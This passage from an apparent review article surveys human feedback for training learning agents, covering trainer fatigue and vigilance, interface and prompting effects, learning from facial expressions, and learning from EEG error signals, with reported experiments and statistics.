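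In comparison-based training, someone has to watch both clips before answering, so a thousand comparisons between five-second clips take nearly three hours of viewing alone. Recent sessions have been much shorter. In the 2025 trial of group comparisons, for example, people spent 21 minutes on each tool. Pref-GUIDE derives its comparisons from ratings, and ten minutes of rating gives it about 5,400 pairs if its groups of ten ratings do not overlap. Its best results, however, pooled the sessions of 50 people.

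### When the feedback stops

According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, earlier research shows that people give less feedback over time and that less of it is positive. In an experiment reported in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) put a Tetris agent online and let 51 people train it as often as they liked for seven days. Feedback declined in all three groups. Everyone who used the ordinary interface had stopped by step 2,800, although the most persistent trainer in the experiment continued for about 20,000 steps.

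The total feedback from a group can fall because people respond less often or because some of them leave. A trainer who responds less or stops may be too tired to notice the agent's mistakes, or may notice them but be too bored to respond. The trainer may also be satisfied because the agent no longer makes mistakes. Some trainers stop on purpose when they see no point in teaching further, as most did in the first TAMER experiment. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would make a trainer respond again.

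| Reason for silence | What should bring the feedback back |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | A rest |
| Boredom | Payment, competition or a more interesting task, even without a rest |
| Satisfaction | A new mistake by the agent |
| Deliberate withdrawal | Evidence that further teaching would help |

Few experiments can distinguish between the reasons people stop giving feedback. Bignold and colleagues ended each session when the trainer either thought the agent had learned the task or got tired of giving advice, so session length reflects both. Researchers could script an agent to fail late in the session to see whether satisfied trainers start responding again. Giving some trainers a rest and others a bonus would help separate fatigue from boredom, and asking people why they stopped would identify many of those who did so deliberately.

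Knox, Glass and colleagues suspected that people cut back sharply on feedback once the agent does reasonably well. Their experiment in *How humans teach agents* (2012) came close to isolating this effect. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were criticizing a recording. Only the first group would have reason to cut back because they thought the agent had learned enough. Over 720 moves, the groups did not differ significantly in how much feedback they gave or in how that amount changed over time. In a Bayesian analysis of the amount of feedback, "no difference" was more than four times as probable as the alternatives. Believing that the agent had learned enough therefore seems to have had little effect in a session of that length.

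However, the instructions may have limited any such effect, because they told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. For their next experiment, Knox and colleagues changed this to "if you feel it is necessary", and people gave less feedback. The comparison is informal because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that the wording of a single instruction can change how much feedback people give.

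### The limits of sustained attention

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on sustained attention to N. H. Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that observers missed more targets as a session went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their own performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging them to pay attention did not. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and that it comes earlier in harder tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

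In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers missed more targets and reacted more slowly as time went on, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Even when people miss nothing, slower reactions are a problem for a program that assumes a fixed delay between the agent's action and the feedback.

Researchers disagree about why observers miss more targets. Observers may lose *sensitivity* (d′), the ability to tell targets from everything else, which signal detection theory measures as the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that the two make. Or they may adopt a stricter *criterion*, meaning that they need a stronger impression before they report a target. Klein and Feltmate stress that observers may also have stopped attending altogether.

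These causes affect a learning agent differently. Suppose a trainer is supposed to press "bad" after every wrong move, and the agent makes 100 wrong moves and 100 right ones. The figures below follow from the theory if impressions are normally distributed and a fresh trainer has a d′ of 2.

| Trainer | "Bad" after wrong moves | "Bad" after right moves | Share of presses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
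| Fresh | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| Stricter criterion | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1) | 69 | 31 | 69% |
| Looks away half the time | 42 | 8 | 84% |

The trainer with the stricter criterion gives about half as much feedback as the fresh trainer, but that feedback is more reliable. The trainer who has lost sensitivity presses the button as often as before, but nearly a third of the presses are wrong. Counting button presses would therefore not reveal this loss of sensitivity, which is the most harmful kind of decline. Algorithms such as Advise, which assume a constant error rate, would also give this trainer's later feedback too much weight.

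Early experiments disagreed about why vigilance declines over time. Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion for responding, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less sensitive to signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports a more recent argument that much of the decline is a strategic shift in how readily people respond. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe an unresolved debate between theories of depleted resources, failing control, motivation and mind wandering. They cite new experiments in which greater motivation and interest lessened the decline, which would be hard to explain if people had simply run out of attention.

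These results apply only loosely to training an agent. In typical vigilance experiments, a target appears about 30 times an hour, whereas a trainer has something to judge every few seconds and can see the agent improve. That may hold attention for longer, but constant judging is also more demanding than waiting. Most experiments with human trainers end within half an hour, so they give little evidence about how people would teach in the second hour.

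Many researchers in interactive evolutionary computation have reported user fatigue as a major problem. In this method, a program generates variants of something that only a person can judge, such as a picture or a coffee blend. The person scores them, and the program combines the favourites into a new set. Scoring ten variants in each of 20 rounds takes 200 judgments. To limit fatigue, researchers design their programs to work with few variants and few rounds.

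### Trying to get more feedback

If a pupil's misbehaviour attracts a teacher's attention, an agent could misbehave whenever its trainer goes quiet. Knox and colleagues tested this idea in their second Tetris experiment. After each move, the program calculated how often the trainer had recently responded, giving most weight to the last few moves:

f = a / b, where a ← 0.2a + (1 if there was feedback, otherwise 0) and b ← 0.2b + 1

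When a trainer has responded to every move for a while, f is 1. One silence reduces it to 0.2, and a second silence reduces it to 0.04. The agent chose at random among its best move, its second-best and three worse ones, and it was generally more likely to choose a worse move when f was lower.

Nineteen students trained an agent that always chose the move it rated best, and 30 trained one that misbehaved when they stopped giving feedback. Another 30 trained an agent that misbehaved when someone in the second group had stopped giving feedback. This last condition tested whether misbehaviour has an effect only when it responds to the trainer's own silence.

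In the full sample, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. Agents that always chose their best move learned more than agents that made deliberate mistakes in response to their own trainer's silences (p = 0.015) or another trainer's (p = 0.024). Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, because a deliberate mistake is hard to notice when an agent already plays badly. Among these trainers, those whose own silences triggered mistakes gave more feedback than those whose agents always chose their best move, but only at p < 0.1.

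Knox and colleagues conclude that an agent can get more feedback by misbehaving, but the evidence is weak. The selection left ten of the 30 people whose agents reacted to them, compared with 16 of the 19 whose agents did not misbehave, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways. The extra feedback didn't produce better agents. Much of it was about poor moves, which does little to help an agent choose between the best few moves. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback.

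Li and colleagues left the agent's play alone and changed what its trainers could see. One group used the ordinary interface. A second also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty. The program calculated this uncertainty from the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

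U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

| | Ordinary interface | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Training time, relative to the ordinary interface | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Steps trained, relative to the ordinary interface | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Key presses, relative to the ordinary interface | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game by the finished agents | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

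People gave significantly more feedback with either display than with the ordinary interface. With the performance display, they trained for much longer but gave only about 30% as many presses per step. With the uncertainty display, they gave about 40% more presses per step. Only the agents trained with the performance display did better than those trained with the ordinary interface, and neither display's difference in lines cleared was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so the ranking of the agents is tentative.

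Extra feedback might not help because, under the formula, any press on an unfamiliar board lowers the uncertainty bar on similar boards, whether the press is right or wrong. A trainer trying to lower the bar can therefore do so with careless feedback, and Li and colleagues showed in a simulation that such a trainer need not improve the agent. They compare this with the management saying "you get what you measure". The performance bar, by contrast, rises only when the agent clears more lines.

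People may also give more feedback when they compete. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) tested this at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. All of them saw their agent's performance, and some also saw the scores and ranks of family members or friends training agents in the same room. These competitors gave more feedback (p = 0.05), but the effect was small (a correlation of 0.10). Their agents scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that game elements have improved both the quantity and the quality of feedback, though the museum results support the claim about quantity better than the one about quality.

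### Fewer signals that carry more information

A designer can also change what the trainer is asked to say. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, ten students judged the car's last action, and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. Those who gave instructions did so on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgments (p = 0.037), or roughly 12 steps compared with 6, given the overall average of 9.15. They also responded to nearly twice the share of steps, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results.

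The difference in accuracy is much clearer. Instructions matched the best action about twice as often as evaluations did. Bignold and colleagues attribute this mainly to late key presses. The car has to accelerate in the same direction for many steps, so an instruction that arrives one step late is usually still correct. But a late "good" may be credited to a different action, because an untrained agent switches between actions almost at random. Instructions would probably lose much of this advantage in a task where the best action changes at every step, or if the program corrected for the trainer's delay.

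Prompting the trainer at set times is another way to collect more signals, but people dislike repeated questions. Bignold and colleagues cite a study in which some teachers said an agent's constant questions made them "turn their brain off". The DLR experiment compared prompted and unprompted feedback.

In Coroiu and colleagues' study, participants wore a headset and sorted objects by colour in a virtual workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. The humanoid stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to indicate whether it had kept enough distance. For 21 participants, this question appeared after every third crate that reached the belt, while 23 could open it whenever they wanted.

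| | Prompted | Self-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 21 | 23 |
| Judgments per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| Share of positive judgments | 93% | 78% |

Prompting produced 76% more judgments, and Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in workload on the NASA-TLX. But their estimate of the difference ranges from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalized scale, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The four excluded people who gave no feedback were probably in the self-initiated group, since the other participants received prompts. Including them would lower that group's average to about 4.5.

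After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. Self-initiated judgments reflected these answers much better than prompted ones did (estimated difference 1.0, 95% interval 0.13 to 1.9). Coroiu and colleagues also calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each judgment. Self-initiated judgments seemed to track the danger to the participant slightly better than prompted ones did, but the interval for this difference just includes zero. They were no better at tracking the danger to the other robots.

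Timing is the likely explanation. People who choose when to respond can do so just after the robot has come too close. But the prompts appeared when a crate had reached the belt, and that success may have encouraged a thumbs up. The wording may also have contributed, because a robot that always stops in time has technically kept enough distance. Prompts that followed close encounters might have given better results, so the experiment does not show that prompting is worse in general.

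Information theory allows a rough comparison of prompted and self-initiated feedback. A yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit, and less if it is predictable. Of the prompted judgments, 93% were positive, so each carried about 0.37 bits on average, compared with 0.76 bits for self-initiated judgments, 78% of which were positive. The 9.22 prompted judgments per person therefore carried at most about 3.4 bits in total, and the 5.24 self-initiated ones about 4.0, or 3.4 if the four silent participants are included in the self-initiated group. By this measure, the extra prompted judgments added almost no information. The robot followed a fixed navigation program and did not learn from feedback, so the experiment could not test which kind would train it better.

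## Learning from facial expressions

A trainer who has stopped pressing buttons may still wince when the agent makes a mistake. If a program could interpret such reactions, the agent could keep learning from people who are no longer trying to teach it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that this would improve the agent "at no cost to the human". They tested the idea with observers who had not been asked to teach.

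### From video to training signal

The observers watched Robotaxi, a game in which a taxi drives around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. To learn from an observer's facial movements, the program has to measure them, match them to an event in the game, estimate what the event was worth and then change the taxi's behaviour.

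The camera takes 30 images per second. For each image, a program called OpenFace estimates the position of the head and the activity of the facial *action units*, which are small movements such as raising an eyebrow or pulling up the corner of the mouth. People sit at different angles to the camera, so EMPATHIC subtracts each person's average head position. It then measures how fast the head moves back and forth to help detect nods and shakes.

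A facial reaction can come shortly before or after the event it relates to. Cui and colleagues marked the reactions in their recordings by hand and found that most occurred between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early ones presumably came from people who saw a crash coming. The version of EMPATHIC that worked best used only images from the event onwards, so each estimate arrives after a short delay.

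A neural network then estimates the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It receives only the measurements of the face, so it might also work for tasks other than the game.

The taxi knows what it has hit but not what the object is worth. There are six ways to assign the three values to the three kinds of object, and the taxi begins by treating all six rankings as equally likely. After each event, it updates them:

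new probability of a ranking ∝ old probability × P(value | face)

Here "value" means the object's worth under that ranking. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The probability that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33% to 50%. Two more reactions like this would raise it to 66% and then 78%. The taxi always follows a nearly optimal plan for the most probable ranking. Weak evidence can add up over repeated reactions, but errors can also add up, as with Advise, for instance if an observer laughs at every crash.

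Besides estimating rewards from emotional information, an agent can use it to choose actions or include it in its state. *Affective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey by Barthet and colleagues, covers all three uses, according to *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026). For example, Cui and colleagues describe a system that predicts when a person would smile and steers the agent's exploration towards those situations.

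### Why a smile is not always praise

A fixed rule, such as +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown, would be much simpler than a trained network, but smiles are ambiguous. People smile when they are frustrated as well as when they are satisfied or amused. Several earlier systems treated smiles as positive feedback, but in the Robotaxi recordings, smiles made up a large share of the reactions and had no strong link to either good or bad events. Nods and frowns were more informative, although no single gesture clearly separated a loss of 1 point from a loss of 5.

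Frowns can also mislead, because a person may frown in concentration and standard emotion classifiers often mistake this for anger (Hong, Kulić and Tian, *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, 2026).

The same problem appears outside the laboratory. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made unplanned ones.

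| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns cover very different lengths of time. The first reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds on average, while a whole visit lasted more than five minutes. People may therefore have smiled more often per minute at errors than at anything else. If so, a rule that rewards smiles would have encouraged the robot's mistakes. A grimace was a much more reliable sign of an error, but people grimaced at only about one error in five.

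### Seventeen observers with money at stake

Cui and colleagues wanted their observers to care about the taxi's score without trying to influence it. They gave 17 people $12 each in poker chips, and each person paid $4 per session to lease a taxi for three sessions. Every point the taxi won or lost was worth a dollar, and participants exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. Participants drove the taxi themselves in a practice session to learn the game. The researchers told them that their reactions would be recorded for research, but not that a program would learn from those reactions.

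The taxi did not learn during these sessions. It switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave the observers plenty to react to.

Before Cui and colleagues trained the network, six of them tried its task themselves. Each watched one recording from every participant, next to a version of the game that showed the objects only as colours, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. The rankings were scored with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of objects is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. One person scored 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one reliably above chance. The other five scored between −0.18 and 0.29. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most of the six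 could not extract much of it.

The network did significantly better than guessing on recordings that Cui and colleagues had held back, one from each of the 17 participants (p = 0.0024). Part of its training was to predict gestures that the researchers had marked by hand. Without this task it still beat guessing, but less clearly (p = 0.02). Both versions had trained on other recordings of the same people, so this test doesn't show how well the network would work on new people. In a separate comparison, it generally did badly on the participants whom the researchers had also found hard to read, perhaps because some people show little on their faces.

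Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the face, including the advantage of each action. The networks memorized their training examples, and on new ones they did no better than always guessing the average. One likely reason is that a face looks almost the same from one step to the next, even when the steps differ in quality. An agent could therefore use these recordings to detect that something good or bad had just happened, but not to get the step-by-step judgments that COACH requires.

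Cui and colleagues then tested the taxi live with ten friends who were not in the training data, running the sessions in the friends' homes because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The taxi now updated its ranking as it drove. It scored better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the ranking with the highest final probability was one that leads to optimal behaviour. Two of the six rankings put passengers first. If both lead to optimal behaviour, guessing would succeed in about a third of sessions, and would succeed in seven or more out of ten only about 2% of the time. The probability of a single ranking came close to 1 in only three sessions. The researchers suspect the results were worse because the friends were unpaid and had no practice drive.

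A random policy is an easy baseline to beat, because the learning taxi always follows some plan. A better comparison would be a taxi that received reactions from someone else's session. It would plan equally well but get no useful information from its observer.

The last test used a robot arm that had to put cans, and nothing else, into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight prepared movements. A version of the network trained only to tell good Robotaxi events from bad ones scored the videos of their faces. Cui and colleagues averaged the scores over each movement and then over everyone who had watched it. The resulting ranking of the eight movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking (p = 0.034). This is encouraging for transfer to new tasks, but the network had already been trained on these participants' faces, and the robot did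 not learn anything. Averaging over several observers probably also helped.

### People who know the camera is teaching

In other studies, people knew their faces were part of the training. Visitors to the Amsterdam science museum trained a Super Mario agent with two keys, and the researchers told some of them that the agent would also use their facial expressions. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) found that these visitors exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier for a program to predict from their faces whether their feedback was positive or negative.

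The instruction also had a drawback for female visitors, who trained worse agents when they knew their faces were being used, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). Li and colleagues had expected facial feedback to harm training in general, so a difference in one subgroup needs confirmation. The result suggests, however, that making faces for a camera can distract a trainer from the task.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) later analysed the museum data offline in *Facial feedback for reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network to estimate the visitors' feedback from their facial expressions. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. But no trainer was watching this agent, so the simulation could not show how people's expressions would change as its behaviour changed.

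In *face valuing*, developed by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton in 2016, the agent also learns from people who know that their facial expressions affect it. According to Cui and colleagues, it learns how good each action is for a given facial expression, using button presses for disapproval as its training signal. The facial expression thus replaces the state, and the agent has no other information about the task. For example, a robot in a corridor could learn to turn round whenever its owner frowns, but not which direction the charger is in.

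A posed smile is explicit feedback, and the trainer can make it large enough for the program to detect. High accuracy with posed expressions therefore shows that software can recognize deliberate signals, but it is little evidence that software can learn from spontaneous reactions, which may last less than half a second, have nothing to do with the agent or not appear at all. Conversely, the weak signal in the Robotaxi recordings does not mean that a trainer who chose to teach by smiling would fail.

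Li and colleagues checked their predictions from a person's face against the feedback that person was giving, while Cui and colleagues checked theirs against the points in the game. If a visitor smiled while praising a bad jump, the museum program would be counted as correct if it predicted praise, but the agent would learn to repeat the jump.

### Voices, gestures and vision-language models

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 uses people's reactions to detect a robot's errors rather than to train it. However, an error detector could supply the negative feedback for a learning algorithm.

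People reacted to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors, but they took 19 seconds on average to react visibly, and the delay varied greatly. A program that analyzed only the few seconds after each event, as EMPATHIC does, would miss many of these reactions or attribute them to something else.

Speech can be more specific than a facial expression. People said something informative about 58% of the errors, for instance that the robot had not pressed hard enough to pierce the coffee capsule. Groups did so for 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. But groups also said roughly four irrelevant sentences per minute, while people on their own said almost nothing irrelevant. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) explores tone of voice as another possible signal.

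Researchers have begun to compare error detectors on shared data. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) describes the previous edition of a competition, which included 101 recorded sessions from 42 people and 581 measurements of face, voice and words. In the first two editions, entrants received such measurements rather than the raw recordings, and no task covered the signs people show before a robot fails.

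People also reveal what they want through their own actions. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas with a robot that fetched ingredients. Their program treats each of a person's actions as evidence that they preferred it to the alternatives, and combines this with button presses about the robot's actions. In simulations, the combination estimated people's preferences better than a single kind of feedback, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. This approach avoids the ambiguity of facial expressions, but works only if the person's actions and the robot's reflect the same preferences.

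Vision-language models, which can describe videos, may help with that ambiguity because they take the surroundings into account. Hong and colleagues showed two Gemini 2.5 models 36 videos of people at a craft table while a robot brought them objects. They scored how similar in meaning the models' descriptions were to those of human observers, with 1 as the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for an older system that combined an emotion classifier with an object detector.

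This advantage came largely from describing the scene. When Flash had to give a single emotion label, as the older system did, it was not significantly closer than that system to the observers' descriptions (0.81 and 0.80). The models' descriptions were also about 0.5 more positive than the observers' on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, while the older system's were about 0.4 more negative. A robot that used the models' descriptions as rewards might therefore get too much praise.

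In a second experiment, 40 people worked with a delivery robot and described their own feelings. Their reports had a similarity of only 0.69 to Flash's descriptions. Part of the drop may come from the different task, or from people reporting their feelings afterwards, but Hong and colleagues think the main reason is that the model can judge only how people look. Each analysis took 6.8 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that must react at once, but a learning program could still apply the result to the earlier action if it recorded when the reaction occurred.

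The program must also work out who a reaction is meant for. *HRIBench* (2025) includes 200 questions about gestures, gaze and posture, in which actors address either a robot or another person. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made basic mistakes on the benchmark, though newer models may do better.

### What implicit feedback costs

Implicit feedback saves effort. Candon and colleagues note that expecting constant explicit feedback from someone busy with a shared task is impractical and can frustrate them. But with implicit feedback, the person still has to watch the agent. The Robotaxi observers sat in a room with nothing else to do, whereas people used their phones during 38% of visits to the coffee robot. About 43% of its returning visitors lost interest and, for example, walked away while it worked.

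People watching an agent also need a reason to care about the result. Cui and colleagues used money as an incentive and let participants choose their taxi's appearance to make them more attached to it. The owner of a household robot already cares whether it breaks a glass, but may not care which of two routes it takes to the kitchen.

An attentive observer may still misunderstand what the agent is doing. Hilpert and colleagues analysed 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents, and found that observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn. If such an observer frowns at a useful exploratory action, the agent may abandon it too soon.

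Learning from facial expressions also requires data that link the expressions to their meaning. EMPATHIC needed recordings of people watching a task with known rewards, and two authors marked the gestures by hand. The participants were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20, and Cui and colleagues warn that the network may work less well for people unlike these participants. Calibrating the model to each person could help. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) detected robot errors with a camera worn around the neck, and their model worked especially well when its training data included the person being tested. Each new user of a household robot might therefore have to spend time watching it succeed and fail before it can learn from their face.

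Recording people also requires their consent. Stiber and colleagues marked the recording area with tape, put up signs and kept recordings only of people who had agreed in writing. The camera that detected approaching visitors stored no video. These precautions suit a hallway experiment, but a robot at home would also film guests and children day after day. Cui and colleagues warn that companies or political campaigns could use the same technology to record reactions to their messages without permission, infer people's beliefs and make the messages more persuasive.

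Consent also affects the data. The Robotaxi participants knew about the camera but learned the details only after their sessions, which a company could not justify in a commercial product. People who know that a robot learns from their faces may start to perform for it, as the museum visitors did, or try to manipulate it. Their feedback then becomes explicit and takes effort again. Perhaps they would forget about the camera after a few weeks, but these experiments were too short to test this.

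## Learning from brain signals

When an agent makes a mistake, its trainer's brain may show a brief change in electrical activity that sensors on the scalp can detect, even if the trainer's face shows no reaction. The response is involuntary, so researchers hope it can provide feedback from people who are busy or who cannot speak or press a button.

### Electrodes and infrared light

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, usually with electrodes in a cap. It can track changes in brain activity over milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain they occur. When someone perceives an error, the voltage at certain places on the scalp dips and then rises, a pattern called the error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that the dip comes about 80 milliseconds after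 people make a mistake, and 200 to 300 milliseconds after they see a message that they were wrong. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) adds that watching an error produces a slightly different response from making one.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but blood flow lags 5 to 7 seconds behind events. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds takes three or four more actions in that time. Researchers can therefore use fNIRS to evaluate longer stretches of behaviour, and EEG to evaluate single actions if the agent acts slowly enough.

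### From a recording to a reward

The error-related potential is mixed with other brain activity, muscle signals and electrical noise, so a program called a decoder has to learn to recognize it from examples, a step known as calibration. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, had people watch a simulated wheeled robot move at random, one action every 1.5 seconds. A route-finding program labelled each action right or wrong. After about 600 actions, or 15 minutes, a small neural network learned to predict the labels from the 0.8 seconds of EEG that followed each action. On about 48 actions held back for testing, it was right 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person. With so few test actions, 55% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

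Calibration requires someone to already know the right actions, which defeats the purpose if the agent has to learn the same task. One solution is to calibrate on an easier task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) trained decoders on a game of catching eggs and used them on a maze. These decoders gave a wrong move in the maze a higher error score than a right one about 81% of the time, compared with 89% for decoders trained on the maze itself.

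The decoder's output is a probability p that the person perceived an error. The simplest reward is 1 − p, so an action with p = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this formula. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used 0.5 − p, which is negative when p is above 0.5. The difference matters if success ends the run, because 1 − p is never negative and can create positive circuits, as generous praise does.

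Both formulas also treat the absence of an error-related potential as approval. A trainer who has looked away produces no such potential, so the agent may receive high rewards whatever it does.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 75% of wrong actions and 75% of right ones. The table shows its output over 1,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Errors detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real errors |
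|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| 10% | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 2% | 15 | 245 | 6% |

As the agent improves, nearly all the alarms become false alarms. This would be a serious problem for a robot that stopped at every alarm, but a learning agent can cope better. Suppose the decoder is right 75% of the time and gives a reward of 1 when it judges an action correct and 0 when it judges it wrong. A correct action then earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.25, however rare errors are, so an agent that tries each action often enough can still find the better one. If the decoder is right only 55% of the time, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent needs about 33 times as many tries to tell them apart equally reliably.

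More tries reduce only the decoder's random errors. If a decoder consistently misses a particular mistake, the agent will learn to make it. Xu and colleagues found that decoders recognized 77% of wrong moves into a new square of the maze, compared with 72% of wrong decisions to stay put.

According to Poole and Lee, the brain's average error-related potential also changes when errors are frequent. In most of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. An agent makes more mistakes than that early in training and fewer once trained, so a decoder calibrated at one error rate may do worse at another. Average detection accuracy in these studies ranged from 54% to 87%.

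### Agents that learned while people watched

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest live test. A robot arm had to learn which of three hand gestures meant left, which meant right and which meant forward. After each gesture, the robot chose a movement, and a decoder checked the person's EEG for an error-related potential. The robot received a reward of 0 if the decoder detected this signal and 1 if it didn't. This was its only reward during the live session.

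| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 7 | 7 |
| Calibration | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Actions while learning | 90 | 60 |
| Decoder accuracy, averaged over right and wrong actions | 91% | 90% |
| Correct robot actions | 89% | 92% |

Choosing at random would have given 33% correct actions, but the researchers had already trained the robot on another person's gestures with simulated, perfect feedback. One person also trained it without this preparation, and learning was still stable. With the simulated robot, errors fell significantly from the first half of the session to the second (p < 0.016). The accuracy figure for the real robot is uncertain because the seven sessions contained only 34 errors. For two people, the decoder missed about half of the errors.

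In another live system described by Achanccaray and colleagues, a humanoid robot learned to use its gaze to tell a person which of three objects it had chosen. The share of correct guesses by the person rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials, though the person was also learning to read the robot.

These tasks involve one choice at a time. Akinola and colleagues tried a longer task, in which a simulated robot had to drive around obstacles to a fixed goal. A person watched it learn and supplied 1,000 decoded judgments, which takes about 25 minutes. From these the program learned which actions the person would probably consider correct. The person then left, and the robot continued learning from a reward for reaching the goal. In this form of control sharing, the robot at first often followed the policy learned from the EEG for a whole run, then gradually stopped using it.

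The robot learned to avoid obstacles and reached the goal more reliably than one trained with the task reward alone. According to Poole and Lee, people whose decoders were more than 65% accurate generally saw this benefit, but results were mixed below that. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) describes a follow-up in which the robot requested feedback only when its choice of action was uncertain. Poole and Lee report that this method produced gains even at 55% to 60% accuracy.

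### Judgments collected before training

Xu and colleagues collected human feedback before the agent began to learn. Five people watched examples of play in simple grid games, and the program turned reactions decoded from their brain signals into an extra reward. The agent then learned from this reward and the game's own. With 20 example runs of the maze, this method needed about 506 judgments per person, 76% fewer than the 2,070 needed to judge every learning step. The researchers report that feedback made learning 2.25 times faster.

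At 1.5 seconds per action, judging every step of a single training run would have taken 52 minutes, but each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game. The results were also averages over ten random seeds. The comparison must therefore have reused recorded reactions, so it does not show how people would have responded to the agent as it improved.

Xu and colleagues also argue that EEG gives better labels than button presses. Online workers given 1.5 seconds per move correctly labelled 74% of right moves in the maze and 53% of wrong ones, after the researchers had removed sessions in which workers responded to fewer than half the moves. In an analysis of 12 people, EEG decoders correctly labelled 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. EEG was therefore better only at identifying errors, and part of that advantage may come from comparing anonymous online workers with laboratory participants.

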